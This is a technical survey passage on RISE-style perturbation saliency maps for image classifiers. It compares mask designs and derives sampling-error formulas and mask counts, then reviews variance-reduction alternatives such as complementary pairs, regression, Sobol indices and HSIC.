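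In the two-photograph sweep, blur strength affected the scores far more than cell shape did. In RISE, interpolation ties the blur to the cell size, so users can't adjust it separately, but VRISE users can set it freely. A blur weaker than RISE's usually gave better scores. Sakowicz did not test square cells with an adjustable blur, which might provide much of the benefit with less computation.

### Cut features and misplaced credit

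Sakowicz describes two side effects of random masks. One, "feature slicing", happens when the border between two cells runs through an important object. The thesis demonstrates this on a photograph of several goldfish. When the polygons were arranged by hand so that each fish had its own cell, the map correctly showed which fish the classifier recognised most confidently. Sakowicz then added a point that split this fish between two cells, and the map ranked a different fish highest. After that fish was split too, the peak moved back to a piece of the first fish.

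The demonstration used p = 0.125, so an undivided fish was completely visible in one mask out of eight, while one cut into two pieces was completely visible in only one out of 64. The classifier responded to the whole fish the same way in both cases. Random offsets and changing polygons reduce the effect because the cuts fall in different places from mask to mask. They can't remove it if an object is much larger than a cell, because every grid then cuts the object somewhere.

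The other effect is "saliency misattribution", in which an irrelevant area gets credit because it was visible together with a relevant one. Sakowicz's example is a picture of a dog and a cat with three cells: the dog, the cat and a neutral background. As p rises towards 0.9, the background's value in the "dog" map approaches the dog's. The cat's cell is less affected because showing the cat lowers the probability of "dog".

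Most of the misattribution in the example comes from the offset of raw RISE values, which the difference map removes but extra masks do not. If the score is 1 whenever the dog is visible and 0 otherwise, the dog's RISE value is 1 and the background's is p, so the background's value rises from 0.125 to 0.9 as p does. Sakowicz says that misattribution fades as the number of masks grows, which is true of credit that comes from chance, for instance when a patch of background is visible with the dog unusually often.

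### Masks that follow the picture

Squares and random polygons don't depend on what the picture shows. In *MFPP* (Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid), Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead make masks from superpixels, using SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. They argue that RISE does well on roughly rectangular objects but worse on other shapes and on groups of tiny objects. MFPP divides each picture five times, into about 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 fragments. It hides random fragments at each scale and adds up all the masks, weighted by their scores as in RISE. The coarse divisions can capture a large object whole, and the fine ones can separate small objects.

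Yang and colleagues used the pointing game to compare the methods on two collections of labelled photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

| Method | Masks | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 | 86.4% | 86.6% | 51.1% | 54.4% |
| Fast-MFPP | 4,000 | 86.1% | 88.7% | 50.6% | 54.5% |
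| MFPP | 20,000 | 87.0% | 89.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% |

The full version of MFPP scores higher than RISE in every comparison, but it uses two and a half to five times as many masks. When both used the same number of masks on VGG16, the superpixel masks did no better than squares. The strongest evidence for superpixel masks comes from ResNet50 on VOC, where Fast-MFPP scored two points higher than RISE with half the masks and took 6.7 seconds per picture instead of 13.5. Adding more scales improved accuracy only up to a point, and accuracy also fell when a single scale had very few or very many fragments.

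The pointing game uses only the highest point of a map, so it is a weak test of whether fragments trace the evidence better. Superpixels did have an advantage on Pihlgren and Främling's measure, which uses the ranking of all the pixels. RISE scored 18.8% with about 49 superpixels and 17.8% with 49 squares, both with soft Gaussian edges.

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) argues for enlarged random grids over superpixels. Superpixel borders follow edges in the image, so they split the feature the network responds to if that feature is itself an edge. Enlarged random grids can cover a feature of any shape. Superpixel borders also stay the same across all masks made from one division of the image, so the effect of a badly placed border isn't averaged out as it is with random offsets. Using several divisions, as MFPP does, or softening the edges reduces this problem.

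### Masks in several colours

All of these masks can show where the evidence is, but not whether its colour matters. To test colour, Hatakeyama and colleagues developed MC-RISE (Multi-Color RISE), which paints over cells instead of fading them out. Each cell has a 50% chance of being painted, in a colour chosen at random from red, green, blue, white and black. MC-RISE enlarges and shifts the grid as RISE does, so the edges of the paint blend into the photograph.

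The result is five maps, one per colour. For each pixel, a map gives the average score with the pixel painted that colour minus the average score with it left alone. The sign is the reverse of the difference map's, so a negative value means that painting the pixel lowers the score. If an area is negative in all five maps, the model probably relies on its shape or texture, since painting it any colour destroys both. A positive value in only one map suggests that the area would be better evidence for the class if it had that colour.

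On a blue traffic sign with a white arrow, the arrow was negative in all the maps, but the area around it was positive for green and blue. A single RISE map can't separate these two kinds of evidence. Hatakeyama and colleagues also examined a "priority road" sign that their model had mistaken for "no vehicles". In the maps for "priority road", red paint at the centre of the sign raised the score strongly. They suggest overexposure had washed out the red in the photograph. This fits the real sign, whose centre is yellow, a mixture of red and green light.

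The MC-RISE paper measures the benefit with an adapted deletion score, which paints over pixels in order of importance, each in the colour that the maps predict will do the most damage. Lower scores are better. For ResNet50 on traffic signs, MC-RISE scored 0.020 and RISE 0.063. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 0.098 against 0.105, and most of the maps differed little between colours. The test favours MC-RISE because a RISE map doesn't show which colour to use. Some of the gap may therefore come from more damaging colours rather than a better choice of pixels.

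The extra maps also all come from the same set of model runs. With 8,000 masks, RISE hides a given cell about 4,000 times, while MC-RISE paints it in each colour only about 800 times, so each colour's average is based on a fifth as many samples.

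## How many masks are needed

Two RISE runs on the same photograph give slightly different maps if each run draws its own masks. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between a Monte Carlo estimate and the value it would reach with unlimited samples. For masks that contain only zeros and ones, the standard error can be calculated from the number of masks, the keep probability and the scores.

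### The error at one pixel

RISE's estimate of a pixel's value S is an average of N terms, one per mask. A term is f/p if the mask shows the pixel, where f is the score, and 0 if the mask hides it. The variance of one term is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The average is S. The square is f²/p² with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it averages E[f² | visible]/p. With N independent masks, the variance of the estimate is

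Var = (1/N) · (E[f² | visible]/p − S²)

and the standard error is its square root.

The formula divides the weighted sum by p · N, the number of masks that should show the pixel on average. Dividing by K, the number that actually showed it, gives an ordinary average of K scores. Since K is close to N · p, the variance of this count-corrected estimate is

Var ≈ Var(f | visible)/(N · p)

The difference between the two formulas becomes clear if E[f² | visible] is written as Var(f | visible) + S². The variance of the plain estimate is then

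Var(f | visible)/(N · p) + S² · (1 − p)/(N · p)

The extra term is there only because K varies by chance from pixel to pixel.

Suppose the scores of the masks that show a pixel have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, with p = 0.5 and N = 4,000. The mean square is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, so the variance of the plain estimate is (0.68 − 0.25)/4,000 and its standard error is about 0.010. The count correction reduces the standard error to about 0.007 without further runs of the model. The plain estimate would need 2.4 times as many masks to reach the same standard error.

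Both errors are inversely proportional to the square root of N, so using four times as many masks halves them. Reducing an error from 0.010 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many masks, or 400,000.

Whether a standard error of 0.010 is small depends on the map. Of the two traffic-sign maps described earlier, the second spans 0.175, or about 17 such errors, but the first spans only 0.007. The first map's standard error is smaller than 0.010 because its scores average only about 0.02. The square of a score between 0 and 1 is never larger than the score, so with S = 0.02 and 4,000 masks the standard error can't exceed about 0.003. That limit is still nearly half the map's range. If the error were that large, the whole map could be noise, since the highest and lowest of 49 independent random errors typically lie about four and a half standard errors apart. The true error is probably smaller, because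 the limit assumes that every masked image scores either 0 or 1.

### Why noise appears as speckle

A model that ignores its input and always returns 0.5 should get a flat map. In the plain estimate, however, each cell's value is 0.5 · K/(p · N), which varies with K, the number of masks that happened to show the cell. With 4,000 masks and p = 0.5, K has a standard deviation of about 32. A cell shown by 2,032 masks gets 0.508, and one shown by 1,968 gets 0.492. Min–max scaling then turns these chance differences into red and blue patches.

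In RISE's soft-edged masks, each pixel's value averages several cells. This averaging spreads the coverage noise into blotches and, away from the edges of the image, reduces it by about a third. On average, a blotch has the same shape as the soft spot that one important pixel produces, because the same overlapping cells create both, so the two are hard to tell apart by eye. Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases in which the map highlights the important features but also contains background noise, which they attribute partly to the limited sample of masks.

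Coverage noise is worst when the average score is high and the contrasts are small, as with the flock of ten sheep. With p = 0.5, a patch with a sheep has a RISE value of 1 and a patch of grass has a value of 0.999. In a plain map from 4,000 masks, the standard error of either value is about 0.016, which is 16 times the gap between them. With the count correction, the sheep patch gets exactly 1, because every mask that shows the sheep scores 1, and the standard error for the grass patch is about 0.0007. To reduce the standard error of the gap to half the gap, the plain estimate needs about 8.4 million masks and the corrected one about 8,200.

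### A worst-case count

The formulas above require the variance of the scores, which nobody knows before running the model. Hoeffding's inequality needs only their range. If N independent terms all lie between 0 and c, the probability that their average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most 2 · exp(−2Nε²/c²). The terms of the RISE average lie between 0 and 1/p, so c = 1/p. For a map with d cells, the chance that at least one cell misses is no larger than the sum of the d separate chances (the union bound). Keeping that sum below δ requires

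N ≥ ln(2d/δ) / (2p²ε²)

For 49 cells, an error of at most 0.05, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and p = 0.5, this comes to ln(1,960)/0.00125, or about 6,065 masks. This calculated figure assumes that the score lies between 0 and 1, the masks are independent, and the grid stays in one place, so that the map has only 49 separate values.

Changing one setting at a time gives these counts:

| Setting changed | Masks required |
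|---|---|
| None | 6,065 |
| 196 cells (14 by 14) | 7,174 |
| All 50,176 pixels instead of 49 cells | 11,610 |
| p = 0.1 | about 152,000 |
| Error of at most 0.01 | about 152,000 |

The number of masks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of regions, so adding regions has little effect. A low keep probability requires more masks because few of them show any given cell.

The bound allows for the most variable scores possible, so it usually greatly overestimates the number of masks needed. In the worked case above, a normal approximation gives about 1,900 masks for the same guarantee, or about 780 with the count correction. However, an error of 0.05 would obscure the map of the first traffic sign. Readers of a heat map mainly notice the contrast between regions, so a guarantee about that contrast would be more useful to them than one about absolute values.

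To plan for contrast, compare a cell whose difference value is D with an irrelevant cell. Their RISE values differ by (1 − p) · D. If D is small, the standard error of that gap in a plain map is roughly the square root of 2(1 − p) · E[f²]/(p · N). Making the gap three standard errors wide takes about

N ≈ 18 · E[f²] / (p(1 − p) · D²)

At D = 0.05, the scores in the worked case require about 9,800 masks. The count correction replaces E[f²] with the variance of f, which lowers the number to about 2,600. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. For the same D and spread of scores, p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 both need 2.8 times as many masks as p = 0.5.

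This also explains why Sakowicz found that maps settled faster but were worse when the masks hid less of the image. At p = 1, where masks hide nothing, the first mask would produce the final map, which would be completely flat.

### What repeated runs show

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and say only that they chose these numbers empirically. They ran the ImageNet test three times, and the deletion score varied by 0.0005 for ResNet50 and 0.0025 for VGG16. These are variations in an average over the whole validation set, in which the errors of single maps largely cancel. In a thesis, Sakowicz repeated the test with the same number of masks and found a spread of 0.0145 for ResNet50, about 30 times as large. This is probably because Sakowicz measured the spread image by image, which is closer to what someone explaining a single photograph would experience.

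Sakowicz also recorded how RISE maps changed as masks accumulated. The figures below are for the 142 photographs with a single labelled object, out of the 200 used to test grid sizes. They are averaged over grids of 16 to 81 cells and two keep probabilities. Similarity is the structural similarity index (SSIM) between maps from repeated runs, where 1 means identical.

| Masks | Deletion (lower is better) | Spread of deletion between runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Similarity |
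|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.616 | 75.9% | 0.957 |
| 250 | 0.111 | 0.030 | 0.639 | 83.1% | 0.982 |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.025 | 0.651 | 83.9% | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.019 | 0.661 | 85.3% | 0.996 |
| 4,000 | 0.091 | 0.013 | 0.670 | 86.6% | 0.999 |

Most of the improvement came within the first 1,000 masks, particularly in the pointing game, which uses only the highest point on the saliency map. Deletion and insertion scores were still improving at 4,000 masks. Photographs with several objects gained more, and their pointing-game accuracy rose from 62.3% at 100 masks to 73.2% at 4,000.

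The similarity column agrees well with the theory. The variance of the noise should fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of masks. If noise causes the gap between the similarity and 1, that gap should fall at the same rate. The gap times N is between 4.3 and 4.8 in all five rows. The spread of the deletion score falls more slowly. As the number of masks rises from 100 to 4,000, the spread falls to a third, while the error of the map values should fall to less than a sixth.

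A similarity close to 1 is weak evidence that a map has used enough masks. Similarity was 0.957 at 100 masks, even though the map's peak missed the object in nearly a quarter of cases. The thesis also compared repeated maps made from 50,000 masks with a 7 by 7 grid and a very low keep probability. Their SSIM was 0.999, but a measure that compares edge directions gave only 0.88.

The number of masks also matters when comparing methods, because noise makes a map's average deletion score worse as well as less certain. On these photographs, going from 1,000 to 4,000 masks improved RISE's deletion score by 0.0066, while replacing square cells with irregular ones at 4,000 masks improved it by 0.0034. If a study gives one method more masks than another, the difference in their scores may therefore reflect the number of masks rather than the method.

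### Agreement between independent runs

Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, ran a stricter check on Aurora, a model that predicts the weather across the globe. GeoXplain is a toolkit for viewing explanations of weather forecasts, and it includes a version of RISE that works with Aurora. The score is one forecast quantity, such as the humidity over the Alps. The masks come from a grid of 18 by 36 cells covering the Earth, and a smoothed copy of the weather data fills the masked areas.

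GeoXplain replaces the plain RISE average with a slope fitted at every location, after subtracting the average forecast from each forecast and the average mask value from each mask value. For masks of zeros and ones, the slopes equal the difference map with the count correction, which removes the coverage noise caused by a large constant forecast.

Even so, maps from two independent sets of 32 masks had a correlation of only about 0.06. With 1,024 masks in each set, the correlation was 0.68. A simple model fits both numbers. Suppose each map is the true pattern plus independent noise whose variance falls as 1/N. The correlation between two such maps is then

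r = N / (N + N₀)

where N₀ is the number of masks at which noise and pattern have equal variance. A correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks makes N₀ about 482, and the formula then predicts 0.06 at 32 masks, as measured. If it continues to hold, a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks. Another model, grid or forecast would have a different N₀, so the 4,300 does not carry over to photographs.

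Koprolin and colleagues also report a "self-correlation", which rose from about 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range. It appears to compare each partial map with the finished map from the same run, because the simple model also gives 0.30 for that comparison. At 1,024 masks, the finished map is compared with itself, so the correlation must be 1.00, although its correlation with a map from a fresh run would be only 0.68. A map that has stopped changing can therefore still contain a lot of noise, because each update shares most of its masks with the one before.

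### Is there a minimum number of queries?

More masks reduce RISE's error, but a better method might produce the same explanation with fewer queries. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) look for a lower limit on the number of queries that any method needs. They treat the explanation as a message and each masked query as one use of a noisy communication channel.

The entropy H is the number of bits needed to identify one explanation among the candidates. If k of d regions matter and every choice of k is equally likely, H is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose k regions from d. The capacity C is the largest number of bits about the explanation that one query can provide. With T queries, the method must obtain an average of H/T bits from each. Karakaya and Ercetin's main theorem is that if H/T exceeds C, the probability of naming the wrong explanation is at least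 1 − e^(−AT), where A is a positive constant, for any choice of queries and any way of analysing the answers. Reliable recovery therefore needs at least H/C queries.

There are about 1.9 million ways to choose 5 important cells out of 49, so identifying the right set takes about 20.9 bits of information. If each query provides at most 0.1 bits, at least 209 queries are needed. At one bit per query, the minimum would be 21.

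Karakaya and Ercetin also prove that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, trying every possible set of regions succeeds as the number of queries grows, provided the required rate is below capacity. In their simulations with 12 regions, 2 of them relevant, this exhaustive search succeeded near the predicted limit, while the kinds of regression that LIME and the related method KernelSHAP use needed more queries.

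The theorem applies to RISE only in a limited sense. One step of its proof requires masks chosen without knowledge of the answer, as RISE's are. But the theorem is about identifying a discrete explanation exactly, such as the correct set of five cells, whereas a RISE map has continuous values, and a user may be satisfied with a peak in roughly the right place. The matching success result is for exhaustive search, so it does not guarantee that RISE will succeed with the same number of queries.

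The noise assumption is a bigger problem, because most image classifiers return the same score whenever they receive the same masked image. Karakaya and Ercetin treat a classifier's departures from a linear model as Gaussian noise, and say this gives a lower bound on capacity. Proving that fewer queries can't work requires an upper bound on capacity, so a query count calculated this way is not a proven minimum for a deterministic, nonlinear classifier.

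RISE can need far more masks than the minimum required to determine each cell's contribution. If a model is exactly linear, with one contribution from each of 49 cells and a constant, 50 suitable masks give 50 equations that determine every value. RISE would still have a sampling error after 4,000 masks, because the varying contributions of the other cells add noise to each cell's average.

Karakaya and Ercetin tested how resolution affects regression when only 300 queries are allowed. Their artificial model added up the brightness of the face in a photograph of an astronaut, plus random noise. Regression recovered the face well when the picture had few superpixels, but the result got worse as their number passed about 150 and collapsed near 300. Regression typically fails at that point because it has as many unknowns as equations. RISE has no such threshold, although it also needs more masks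 for finer grids.

### Software defaults

RISE implementations use between 800 and 8,000 masks by default. TorchRay, the library from Facebook Research, uses the 2018 settings for ResNet50. Xplique uses the same grid and keep probability but half as many masks. MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, fixes the number at 6,000 and has no parameter for changing it.

DIANNA and MUPPET use the fewest masks. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* sets 1,000, and MUPPET's documentation gives 800.

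| Software | Masks | Grid | Keep probability | Masks that show a given cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchRay | 8,000 | 7 by 7 | 0.5 | about 4,000 |
| MindSpore | 6,000 | 10 by 10 | 0.5 | about 3,000 |
| Xplique | 4,000 | 7 by 7 | 0.5 | about 2,000 |
| DIANNA | 1,000 | 8 by 8 | chosen for each image | about 100 to 900 |
| MUPPET | 800 | 7 by 7 | 0.1 | about 80 |

The last column matters more than the number of masks. If the scores vary equally, an average of 80 scores has a standard error seven times that of an average of 4,000. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained models, sets the number of masks and cells through a preset that balances speed against quality. A published map therefore needs the preset or the actual numbers beside it.

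DIANNA chooses its keep probability by trying nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 masks each and taking the one that makes the scores vary most. These trials increase the number of queries from 1,000 to 1,900. DIANNA measures the variation for whichever class varies most, which may not be the class the user wants to explain.

TorchRay, MindSpore and DIANNA, the three packages whose code is quoted here, do not divide by the number of times each pixel was visible, so their maps contain the coverage noise described above. A user who has the masks and scores can remove most of this noise by subtracting the average score from every score before computing the weighted sum. This changes the offset of the map but not the contrasts it is meant to estimate.

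### A stopping test

No fixed number of masks suits every picture, but splitting the masks into two halves shows whether a particular map has had enough. The test needs no extra runs of the model:

1. Build one map from the odd-numbered masks and another from the even-numbered ones.
2. After every few hundred masks, compute the correlation between the two maps across all pixels.
3. Stop when the correlation has stayed above a chosen level for two checks in a row, or when the budget runs out.
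4. Average the two maps to get the final one.

The final map is more reliable than a map made from either half of the masks. If the two half-maps have a correlation of r, then under the simple model used for GeoXplain, two full maps would have a correlation of 2r/(1 + r). For r = 0.8 this is 0.89, and the full map's correlation with a map made from unlimited masks would be about the square root of that, or 0.94.

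Subtracting one half's map from the other's and dividing by two gives a map of the noise. The root mean square of this noise map over its pixels estimates the standard error of the final map. A peak that rises only one or two standard errors above its surroundings is unreliable. If only the peak's location matters, checking that it is in the same place in both halves' maps may be enough.

A correlation that stays near zero can mean that the score hardly depends on which cells are visible. This happens with the flock of sheep at a keep probability of p = 0.5, where lowering p would help far more than adding masks. The halves also share the same grid size and fill value, so their maps can correlate strongly even when both are too coarse or reflect the fill.

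The two sets of masks must be independent. TorchRay and OpenVINO both seed their random number generators with 0 by default, so running either program twice with the same settings produces the same masks and the same map, and this agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Changing the seed for the second run fixes this.

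## Getting a usable map from fewer model runs

RISE needs thousands of masks mainly because each cell's average also includes random variation from all the other cells. Centring, complementary masks and regression remove some of this noise and still estimate the difference map. Sobol and HSIC attribution also need fewer runs, but they measure a different quantity, so their maps would differ from RISE's even with unlimited masks. Adaptive methods use early results to place later masks.

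### The same map with less noise

Suppose the score is a constant plus a contribution a(c) from each visible cell c, and p = 0.5. Write s(c) = +1 if a mask shows the cell and −1 if it hides it, and μ for the average score. Then

f = μ + ½ · Σ a(j) · s(j)

At cell c, the difference map gives each score the weight 2 · s(c). Since s(c)² = 1, each mask contributes

2 · s(c) · f = a(c) + 2μ · s(c) + Σ a(j) · s(j) · s(c)

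where the last sum runs over all cells except c. The first term is the right answer. The other two average to zero over all masks, but in a limited sample they are noise, with variances of 4μ² and the sum of the other cells' squared contributions.

Subtracting the average score from every score (centring) removes almost all of the μ term, the coverage noise described in the previous section.

Complementary masks come in pairs, and the second mask shows exactly the cells that the first one hides. Averaging the two contributions gives

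s(c) · (f(mask) − f(complement)) = a(c) + Σ a(j) · s(j) · s(c)

Here μ cancels exactly. The sum does not cancel, because s(j) and s(c) both change sign and their product stays the same. For an additive score and the same number of runs, pairing has twice the variance of centring because each pair takes two runs.

Pairing helps more when cells interact. Any part of the score that depends on the product of two signs is the same for a mask and its complement, so the subtraction removes it. In the earlier bicycle example, a mask and its complement always score the same, so every pair gives each wheel the correct difference value, zero. With independent masks, the estimate would get close to zero only after averaging over many masks.

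Pairing each mask with its complement requires p = 0.5, because the complement of a mask that shows 10% of the cells shows 90% of them. The pairing also works with soft-edged masks if both masks in a pair use the same offset.

Regression removes the remaining sum by fitting a constant and all the cell contributions at once, so the effects of other cells no longer count as noise. If the score is additive over 49 cells, 50 suitable masks determine it exactly.

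For a numerical comparison, suppose ten of the 49 cells each add 0.08 to the score, the other 39 add nothing, and the constant is 0.1. The average score is then 0.5. The table shows how many model runs are needed for a standard error of 0.004 at a cell that adds nothing.

| Estimate of the difference map | Variance per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.064 | 66,500 |
| Complementary pairs | 0.128 | 8,000 |
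| Centred | 0.064 | 4,000 |
| Regression | 0 | 50 |

Real scores are not additive, and regression can't remove the variation that a linear fit doesn't explain. When there are many more masks than cells, the share of the variance left unexplained is roughly the fraction of centring's runs that regression needs. If the fit explains 80% of the variance, regression needs about a fifth as many masks as centring. For the flock of ten sheep with p = 0.5, a linear fit explains only about 1%, so regression saves almost nothing. Pairing doesn't help there either, and lowering p is still the remedy.

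Random offsets also complicate the regression, because a cell covers a different part of the picture in every mask. The simplest solution is to use a few fixed offsets, fit a regression for each, and average the enlarged maps.

### Regression and pairing at equal numbers of runs

In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) tested regression with complementary pairs on eight tabular datasets, such as census and medical records. They estimated the Banzhaf value, which the difference map also estimates at p = 0.5. Most of their models were decision trees, for which they could compute the true values. They gave every method 20 model runs per feature.

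One competitor was the same difference of averages as the count-corrected difference map. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) introduced this estimator under the name "maximum sample reuse", because it uses every run to estimate every feature. Under the additive formula above, its predicted error is the sum of the variances for K features divided by the sum of the squared true values. This equals (K − 1)/N, or about 0.05 at 20 runs per feature. Liu and colleagues measured median errors between 0.037 and 0.055.

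Regression with pairs had median errors of 0.0012 or less on all eight datasets. The difference of averages would need about 830 runs per feature, roughly 40 times as many, to reach 0.0012. Regression without pairs was less accurate, but Liu and colleagues fit no constant term, so pairing may have helped partly by removing the average score, which centring does without extra model runs.

A third method changes one feature at a time and leaves the others as they are. Each pair of runs gives information about only one feature, and *Data Banzhaf* derives a worst-case bound in which reusing every run for all features reduces the number of runs needed by a factor equal to the number of features. But Liu and colleagues found that, with the same number of runs, the one-at-a-time method was more accurate than the difference of averages on every dataset, with medians from 0.002 to 0.017. The two inputs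 in each pair share all their other features, so most of the noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Regression can also be nonlinear. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit either a linear model or decision trees to the scores. They compute the fitted model's exact importance values, then estimate a correction from its errors on runs left out of the fit. The correction keeps the result unbiased even when the fit is poor, and a good fit leaves little noise.

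On tabular datasets with at least 30 features, 40 runs per feature gave Banzhaf values with an average relative squared error of about 0.00015 using the linear fit and 0.00006 using trees. However, the models being explained were random forests, which are sets of decision trees, so the test suited the tree fit. Witter and colleagues found that, with few runs, trees were less accurate than an established linear method. An image classifier that needs to see only one of ten sheep is harder for both fits than most of these models, so the 40-fold saving is best read as what regression can do when features act mostly separately.

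GeoXplain, the weather toolkit from Koprolin and colleagues, fits a slope for each cell separately, so the slopes still include noise from the other cells. A joint regression on its 648 cells would need more than 648 masks.

### Sobol indices measure variance

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) measures how much each cell contributes to the variation in the masked images' scores. It does this with Sobol indices, which engineers use to find the inputs that matter most in a simulation.

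The first-order index is the share of the variance that a cell accounts for by itself:

F(c) = Var( E[ f | M(c) ] ) / Var(f)

The inner average is the mean score for a given mask value at c, taken over everything the other cells might do. The total index adds all the cell's interactions with other cells:

T(c) = E[ Var( f | all cells except c ) ] / Var(f)

It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other cell were fixed and only c could change.

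Both indices have a simple relation to the difference map D when masks contain only zeros and ones. Let Δ(c) be the change in the score when cell c goes from hidden to visible and the other cells stay as they are. D(c) is the average of Δ(c), and

F(c) = p(1 − p) · D(c)² / Var(f)

T(c) = p(1 − p) · E[ Δ(c)² ] / Var(f)

The first-order index is therefore a squared and rescaled difference map. The total index squares each change before averaging, so positive and negative changes can't cancel. In the bicycle example, each wheel's difference value and first-order index are both zero, but its total index is 1.

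Squaring also discards the sign. In the earlier additive example, the contributions were 0.3, 0.2, 0 and −0.1. The total indices are 0.64, 0.29, 0 and 0.07, so region D, which lowers the score, ranks above region C, which has no effect. In a map for "suit", the necktie could appear as important evidence even though it counts against that class. Dividing by the variance removes the overall size of the effects, so a class the model hardly responds to can have indices as high as those of a class it predicts confidently.

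### Estimating the total index

Fel and colleagues use masks with every level of dimming between 0 and 1. They take the levels from a quasi-random sequence, a fixed list of points that fills the space of possible masks more evenly than random draws, which leave clumps and gaps. The Jansen estimator then works as follows:

1. Draw two sets of N masks, A and B.
2. For each of the K cells, copy all the masks in A and replace that cell's values with those from B.
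3. Run the model on A, on B and on the K sets of copies.
4. For each cell, average the squared differences between the scores of A and those of the copies, halve the result, and divide by the variance of the scores of A.

The halving is necessary because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance. The method takes N runs for A, N for B and N for each of the K cells, or N(K + 2) in total. With N = 32 and an 11 by 11 grid, that is 3,936 runs. Only the first-order index uses the scores of B, so a user who wants just the total index can skip those 32 runs.

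An original mask and its copy differ in a single cell, as in the one-at-a-time method above. If that cell is irrelevant, all 32 differences are exactly zero, whereas RISE would give the cell a noisy value. If the cell is relevant, 32 differences give only a rough estimate of the index. The typical error would be a quarter of the index if the differences were independent and normally distributed.

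Fel and colleagues measured how quickly maps stabilise on 500 ImageNet photographs, using 7 by 7 grids and the classifier EfficientNet. They compared each map with a 10,000-run map from the same method by rank correlation, which is 1 when the order of importance is identical. Between 1,000 and 7,000 runs, the correlation rose from 0.8 to 0.97 for Sobol and from 0.65 to 0.73 for RISE. It measures stability rather than accuracy, because each method is compared only with itself. The RISE maps were plain averages, so some of the gap between the methods is coverage noise that centring would have removed.

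In the pointing game, Sobol scored between 0.8 and 3.8 percentage points higher than RISE on VOC and COCO, using 3,936 runs to RISE's 8,000. Its deletion scores were also better on all four classifiers tested, for example 0.121 against 0.127 on ResNet50V2, an updated ResNet50. Sobol scored 0.123 with 1,968 runs, but its score worsened to 0.151 with 492. Its advantage on deletion could also come from its 11 by 11 grid, which was finer than the standard RISE grid. In Sakowicz's tests, a finer grid alone improved RISE's deletion score by a similar amount.

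RISE does clearly better on insertion, scoring 0.546 against 0.370 for the Sobol method on ResNet50V2, with similar gaps on the other classifiers. Fel and colleagues give the insertion score less weight because it mostly tests images close to the starting image and far from the original photograph. That justifies interpreting the two scores differently, but it doesn't make the Sobol map a better substitute for someone who wants to know which few regions are enough for the prediction.

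In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) credits quasi-random sequences with halving the computing time. The benchmark can't confirm this, because Sobol took 6.4 seconds per map and RISE took 13.2, about the same ratio as their numbers of runs, and the experiment didn't vary the sampling method separately.

Fel and colleagues also report that first-order indices scored much worse on deletion than total indices (0.170 against 0.121), and conclude that interactions matter. Sampling error may account for part of this gap. The first-order estimate compares B with the copies, each of which shares only one cell with B, so the effects of all the other cells add noise.

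To restore the sign, they multiply the total index by the sign of the change in the score when a plain occlusion hides the cell. This helped in the pointing game on COCO, where photographs often contain several kinds of object, but it worsened the deletion score on every classifier. Occlusion also can't supply a sign when the evidence is redundant. If hiding one of several sheep leaves the score unchanged, the sign is zero and so is the signed index.

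### HSIC compares whole distributions

The Jansen estimator needs more model runs as the number of cells grows. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) avoids this by using the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Each run contributes to the estimate for every cell, as in RISE. The method hides each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with probability one half and uses either 764 or 1,536 runs.

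For n masks, the estimate at one cell is

HSIC = trace(K · H · L · H) / (n − 1)²

K and L are tables with one entry for every pair of masks. In the simplest version, an entry of K is 1 if both masks treat the cell the same way and 0 otherwise. An entry of L is close to 1 if the two masks have similar scores and falls towards 0 as the scores move apart. H subtracts the row and column averages. The result is large if masks that treat the cell the same way also tend to have similar scores.

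HSIC compares the whole distributions of scores with the cell visible and with it hidden, not just their averages as the difference map does. It can therefore detect a cell that makes the scores more variable without changing their average. If L contained plain products of scores instead of similarities, HSIC at p = 0.5 would equal D²/8, the difference map squared and rescaled. Like the Sobol index, HSIC has no sign.

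HSIC for single cells still misses the bicycle wheels, because the scores have the same distribution, half 0 and half 1, whether the first wheel is visible or hidden. Novello and colleagues can find such cases by computing HSIC for two cells jointly and subtracting the two individual values. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They chose this picture for illustration, and many others show no significant interactions.

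Their comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photographs includes all three methods:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.554 | 0.485 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 runs | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.470 | 0.387 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.481 | 0.395 | 1.7 |

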